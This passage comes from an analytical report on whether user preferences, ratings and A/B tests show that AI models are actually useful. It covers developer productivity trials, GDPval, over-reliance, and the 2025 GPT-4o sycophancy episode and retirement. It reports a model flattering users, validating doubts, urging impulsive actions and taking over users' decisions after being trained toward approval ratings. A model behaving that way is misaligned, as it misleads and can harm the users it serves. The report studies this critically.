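The size of the slowdown also depends on the calculation. Lijo reanalysed the data and got 19% or 24%, depending on which average he used, and 34% when he didn't correct for the AI tasks being slightly harder by chance. Because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

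The result shouldn't be applied to programming in general. These developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, so AI had less to add. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with Copilot.

The result is also out of date, and METR has found it difficult to replace. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated from that trial that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial (95% interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back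 some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

Task selection probably affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. A strong preference for AI can therefore remove from a study the tasks needed to test whether that preference is justified.

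Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results in May. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference may be that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long but isn't important to the project. A model can quickly do exactly what that researcher asked without helping the project much.

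METR warns that the reported gains may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could view published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

### Checking and over-reliance

People can save time with AI by checking its work less. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks far more productive but leaves the two wrong figures for somebody else to deal with.

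Dell'Acqua and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with management consultants, which Lijo summarises. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked 25% faster. The experimenters also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the model handled badly. Consultants with the model were faster on this task too, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. A preference test would detect this danger only if it included tasks of the second kind and raters who could recognise the wrong answer.

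Lijo's mathematical model describes how trust affects both speed and errors. A user checks a draft for as long as checking seems worth the time. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it then takes R minutes, while missing it costs c minutes later. Under the model's assumptions, a user who knows the true error rate should stop checking altogether once that rate falls below

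q† = κ / (c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. While the AI's error rate is above this threshold, users let defects through at a rate of 0.85% however good the AI is, because they spend less time checking when the AI is better. Improving the AI therefore makes the work faster but doesn't make the finished product more accurate until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

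If a user underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, m times as many defects get through. The total loss, including time lost later to the defects, is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task. For m = 10, the user finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses about 33 minutes overall. So if a new model makes as many errors as its predecessor but seems more trustworthy, it could win a preference test and still make its users less accurate.

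Lijo tested this part of the theory on an AI reviewer that was checking another AI's drafts against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained ten times fewer errors than they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This isn't direct evidence about people, but there is some in an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where people checked an assistant's answers less after it had asked them clarifying questions. Over-reliance doesn't always outweigh the benefit of advice, though. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people made more accurate decisions after chatting with a somewhat sycophantic model.

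### Blind comparisons of finished professional work

Some preference tests come closer to measuring usefulness. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), models do professional tasks, such as preparing the accounts of a music tour, and produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations or other files. Experts then compare a model's file with a human professional's for the same task, without knowing which is which. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks with their reference files.

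Experts who compare sets of accounts are judging work that a client could use. They are also better able than most raters to notice errors, so they should be harder to mislead about correctness. A professional's work is a more informative baseline than an earlier model's, because matching it is meaningful without knowing how good the earlier model was. The professional's work also stays the same, so testers can compare several generations of models against it.

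Experts judge each file before anyone has relied on it. A spreadsheet with a disastrous formula loses a single comparison, just like a spreadsheet with an ugly layout. An expert who didn't commission the work also has to guess what the requester wanted, though a detailed brief with source files leaves less to guess than a typical chat message. Because the brief is detailed, the test gives a model little credit for working out what a vague request means.

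The comparison also leaves out the time people spend reviewing and redoing the model's work. According to Lijo, OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. In the GDPval paper, the estimated speedup from GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times when an expert reviews its output and redoes whatever fails. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model's work were always acceptable.

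That limit implies that reviewing a file takes about 28% of the time needed to do the task by hand. If the expert always reviews the model's file, and redoes the task from scratch whenever the file isn't good enough, the total time compared with working alone depends on how often the file is acceptable:

| Share of files that are acceptable | Total time compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| 20% | 108% |
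| 50% | 78% |
| 60% | 68% |

If fewer than 28% of the files are acceptable, the expert would finish sooner without the model. Above that threshold, each additional percentage point saves about 1% of the time the work would take by hand. The calculation assumes that the expert recognises every bad file. It also treats every rejected file as worthless, although a file that loses to a professional's version may need only a small correction.

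Replacing the experts with a language model makes the test cheaper but less informative. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work on GDPval tasks with the experts' files, hiding which was which and balancing the order. When other language models were also tried as judges, pairs of judges agreed in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases. This is similar to the agreement among InstructGPT's human raters, but it doesn't show that the judges agree with professionals.

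Ties also count as successes on this measure, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI is as good as the experts. If the two were equally good and 30% of comparisons were ties, AI would win or tie 65% of the time.

### Preference and performance for a model and its successor

A direct test of whether preference predicts usefulness would measure both for a new model and its predecessor. RealHumanEval comes close by comparing the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o. Programmers rated GPT-4o slightly more helpful, at 6.9 against 6.3, but their task completion times did not differ significantly. They also rated their own success a little lower with GPT-4o, at 8.4 out of 20 against 9.3.

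The study is too small to show that people liked the newer model more without benefiting from it. Task times had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If that is the spread between participants, two groups of 30 would have to differ by about 110 seconds per task for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would probably have missed a smaller but still useful improvement. The GPT-4o group also joined later and was not randomly assigned, so its members may have differed from the others in ability.

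In Wu and colleagues' writing experiment, satisfaction and speed both improved, but the researchers had trained the model to consider later turns of the conversation. A model trained only to win votes on single answers might not improve both.

Developers rely on preference tests in large part because of cost. With the same spread in task times, detecting a 5% improvement in speed, or 20 seconds per task, would take about 920 programmers for each model, while about 400 independent votes are enough to detect a win rate of 57%. METR's first trial paid for roughly 490 hours of work at $150 an hour, or about $74,000, and its estimate of the slowdown still ranged from 2% to 39%.

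A developer could keep the cost down by measuring performance on a sample of tasks and collecting votes on many more. In the sample, users could do similar tasks with each model, in random order and without knowing which was which, and then say which they preferred. Auditors who also didn't know which model was used could check the finished work for defects. If users often preferred the model they made more mistakes with, the developer would know not to rely on votes for that kind of task.

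## Preference signals from models in use

Once a model is in use, its developer can learn what people prefer without paying raters. Users bring their own requests, and the developer can record what they click and whether they come back. Before a full release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of ChatGPT users, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns.

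All these signals come from people who know their own intent. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) suggests how much that matters. Users rated their conversations with an assistant from 1 to 5, and three annotators later rated 100 of the transcripts from the user's perspective. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own, so outside raters can agree among themselves and still misjudge how satisfied the user was. The users' ratings may also reflect more than the assistant's performance, since users who finished their task gave the highest average rating, 4.17.

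### What each signal measures

| Signal | What the user does | Main difference from a blind head-to-head rating |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Rates an answer or conversation | There is no second answer, and most people may not bother to click |
| Choice between two offered answers | Picks one and carries on | The user wants to get on with a task and may choose hastily |
| Regenerated answer | Asks for another attempt | The user doesn't say what was wrong, if anything |
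| Return visit | Uses the product again | Habit, price and rival products also matter |

Among the preference signals from models in use, a user's choice between two offered answers is the closest to a blind test, provided the developer hides which model wrote which. A request to regenerate an answer is harder to interpret. A tenant who wants an email about the heating may ask for a second version because the first was too friendly, or may like the first and want to see an alternative.

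Thumbs ratings depend on who clicks. If a share s of users is satisfied, and satisfied users click thumbs-up with probability u while the others click thumbs-down with probability d, the proportion of ratings that are positive is

su / (su + (1 − s)d).

Suppose two models each satisfy 90% of their users, and 3% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. If 1% of the old model's satisfied users click thumbs-up, 75% of its ratings will be positive. If the new model compliments its users and 2% of the satisfied ones click thumbs-up as a result, 86% of its ratings will be positive, even though it satisfies the same share of users.

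The mix of people who give ratings can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of Anthropic's Claude in *Who's in Charge?* and noted that as models improve, fewer people may give feedback about simple failures. Other kinds of conversation would then make up more of the ratings. Comparing a new model's ratings this year with its predecessor's last year could therefore mislead, even if both figures are accurate.

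An A/B test avoids that problem by running both models at once. The developer randomly assigns users to one model or the other and compares the two groups' ratings, return visits or other signals. Unlike a rater in a head-to-head test, nobody has to see both models' answers. The groups can be large enough to reveal very small differences. With 100,000 users in each group, about half of whom return the next day, the standard error of the difference in return rates is

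√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points.

A true difference of 0.63 points would then be statistically significant about 80% of the time. A larger sample makes the measurement more precise but doesn't reveal the cause of the difference, which could be that people return because a model flatters them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o shows how using preference signals from models in use can go wrong. The company started releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025, finished the next day, and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

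OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

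OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. It initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Before the release, the offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests also seemed to show that users liked the new version. OpenAI published no figures from these tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and four employees told them that users preferred this version's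 responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Experienced staff also spent time with each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries evidence of a clearer warning, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but OpenAI would then have had stronger evidence of a problem than a vague feeling.

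Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring feedback and other signals, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Besides the unpleasant flattery, the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, which OpenAI considered a possible risk to people's mental health.

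### What the withdrawn update establishes

In this episode, favourable short-term signals coexisted with behaviour that OpenAI judged harmful to users. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't establish that the thumbs ratings alone caused that behaviour. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The update was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of them.

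It is also unclear whether the update made GPT-4o worse at working out what people wanted. Missing the joke about the cereal cafe looks like a misunderstanding, but users who wanted reassurance may well have got it, as in the experiments on sycophantic advice.

The A/B tests were badly suited to detecting the problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, which are also among the signals it uses to judge A/B tests. An average can also hide rare harm. If a new model seriously harms one user in 1,000, and all of them switch from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the proportion of positive ratings falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A slightly more pleasant tone for everyone else could easily offset that drop.

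Comparing the update only with its predecessor could also hide part of the problem, because the predecessor had some of the same fault. Shortly after the release, Sam Altman said that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that one of those updates was the March version that OpenAI restored.

OpenAI's first response was to promise that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. Its second account promised changes to how it approves releases:

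- Problems with behaviour, including personality and hallucination, can block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Evaluations of sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some models will go through an additional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers give direct feedback before release.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

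The first change matters most, because better evaluations would not have helped if OpenAI had let the A/B results override them. It also moves part of the decision from users to staff, who know the company's guidelines but not what each user wanted.

### The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

In August 2025, users complained about the opposite change. On 7 August, GPT-5 became the default model in ChatGPT, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. Many said the new model was cold. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again as an option.

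GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for another six months. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, the company had made newer models warmer and let users adjust the models' tone.

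That 0.1% is weak evidence of what people preferred. Users had to select GPT-4o, while the newer model was the default. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back after feedback from paying subscribers, and if only subscribers could choose it, a percentage of all users understates its popularity among those who had the choice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so even 0.1% would be 800,000 people.

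### Reasons for the protest

Someone might want GPT-4o back because they disliked GPT-5's answers, because their workflow had broken, because they were attached to GPT-4o, or because OpenAI had taken the choice away. Only the first reason directly concerns answer quality. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from roughly the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described emotional attachment. These figures include the 6% that described both.

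People who complained about GPT-5's answers often named specific faults, saying it was less creative, less nuanced and unreliable for complex work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. But evaluators in Surge AI's blind test were close to evenly split, so most people probably did not find GPT-5's answers much worse, although long-standing users of GPT-4o may have had different tastes from these evaluators.

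A new model can seem worse than an equally good old one because it disrupts users' habits. Some people had spent a long time learning which prompts worked with GPT-4o and had built their work around its output. One had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a "huge blow". Such habits have some bearing on how well a model understands intent. If the tenant has learned that "quick note to landlord" makes GPT-4o write three polite sentences, and GPT-5 responds with a page of options, GPT-5 has missed something that GPT-4o got right. But the tenant helped GPT-4o get it right by learning what to type, and could probably learn to do the same with GPT-5.

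Attachment is different because a better answer may not satisfy someone who misses a particular companion. One user had named their GPT-4o companion Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the whole protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than "a rational assessment of capability loss". That goes too far, because many of Lai's posts give practical reasons, and people who grieve for a model can also be right that its replacement writes worse stories.

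Lai found that posts mentioning the loss of choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights, with 27.7% doing so compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, though there were only 31 of these. There was no clear difference in expressions of grief or attachment. The link with rights partly follows from the wording, since someone who says a change was forced on them is already close to claiming a right to choose.

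*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) gives better evidence that choice can affect ratings. In this experiment, people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human, and some got the partner they hadn't chosen. Those who chose the AI and got it had a better experience than those who got it against their wishes, even though the AI's replies were no more empathic in one group than in the other. The choice was between an AI and a human rather than between two AI models, so the effect of losing GPT-4o may have been smaller. Still, some users could have rated GPT-5 lower because they hadn't chosen it.

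A developer could separate these reasons with a few tests. It could take requests from long-standing users and show them both models' answers without labels, which would remove most of the effect of attachment and lost choice. It could then repeat the test after those users had spent a month with the new model, to see whether the preference fades as they adapt. Outsiders can no longer do this properly for GPT-4o. Wu reports that the latest fixed version OpenAI offers to developers dates from November 2024, which is not the version people were using when the protests began.

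Protesters are also not a representative sample of users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months, but they all carried the same hashtag, so they show why people wanted GPT-4o back, not how many did. OpenAI changed course after loud complaints in both April and August. The April complaints were easier to assess because anyone could read the model's praise for a bad idea and see what was wrong with it.

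### Immediate approval and later regret

Sharma and colleagues used Claude users' thumbs ratings to examine whether people approve of conversations that may harm them. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions by whether they could distort a user's beliefs or made personal judgements and decisions for the user, such as by writing a complete message to a romantic partner. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average.

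However, ratings were much lower than average for conversations in which users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't really theirs. Some users had sent a message the model wrote for them, then came back to say that it "wasn't me" or that they instantly regretted it. But ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

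This suggests that thumbs ratings can reflect regret, but only if the user has noticed the problem and returns to the same conversation. The comparison is partly circular, because expressing regret was one of the signs used by the classifier. It also doesn't show that users prefer harmful answers to more cautious ones, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

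Anthropic's reward model appeared more neutral than the company's users. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The answers it picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random, so on these prompts it did little to worsen or correct the problem.

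*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some had no AI, while the rest discussed personal matters every other day with a model that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People with the sycophantic model felt more understood by it than those with the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. The model kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase can't have come from it building up knowledge of the user.

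By the end, people with the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though this measure was exploratory. They spent about as much time with other people as before, and the model had no significant effect on how well understood they felt by those people.

The experiment also casts doubt on OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic model more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. A developer surveying them about the model at the end would have got much the same answer as on the first day. The researchers found the drawbacks only by asking about other parts of people's lives.

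In a separate test, 500 people talked to all three kinds of model, unlabeled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was picked by 54.6%. They were more likely than other participants to say that their choice had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A developer that saw only the votes might conclude that the sycophantic model was best at understanding users. Giving people control over a model's personality, as OpenAI now does, wouldn't prevent this, because many would choose the sycophantic one.

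### How OpenAI weighs the signals

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". That is close to measuring whether a model served the user's purpose. But OpenAI didn't explain how it measures this, and said it also treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

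Return visits are an ambiguous sign of whether a model understood the user. A person may come back because the email it drafted to their landlord worked or because it didn't. In a study by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more.

Developers also face commercial pressure to increase return visits. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer can pursue that goal by making a model more useful, but the number of daily users alone won't show whether it did.

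OpenAI's statement of January 2026 puts more emphasis on user control. OpenAI said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth. These settings help convey intent, since someone who selects a brief, plain style has stated a preference the model would otherwise have to infer. But the settings don't show what a user wants from a particular request, since the same person may want sympathy in the evening and a blunt edit the next morning.

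### The case for signals from use

A developer would still be wrong to ignore these signals, because they cover requests that no test designer would have thought of and come from people who will live with the result. The tenant, for example, will actually send the email, and may return a week later to say that the heating is still off. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so thumbs-down ratings are useful for finding faults even if a thumbs-up is harder to trust.

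Users also helped expose the sycophantic update within two days, after offline evaluations had missed it. They did so partly by describing what was wrong, information that click counts don't provide. A developer could collect more of these descriptions by asking a random selection of users to briefly explain their ratings, so that the most vocal users don't dominate. It could ask some of them a week later what they did with the answer and how it turned out, such as asking the tenant whether the landlord had fixed the heating.
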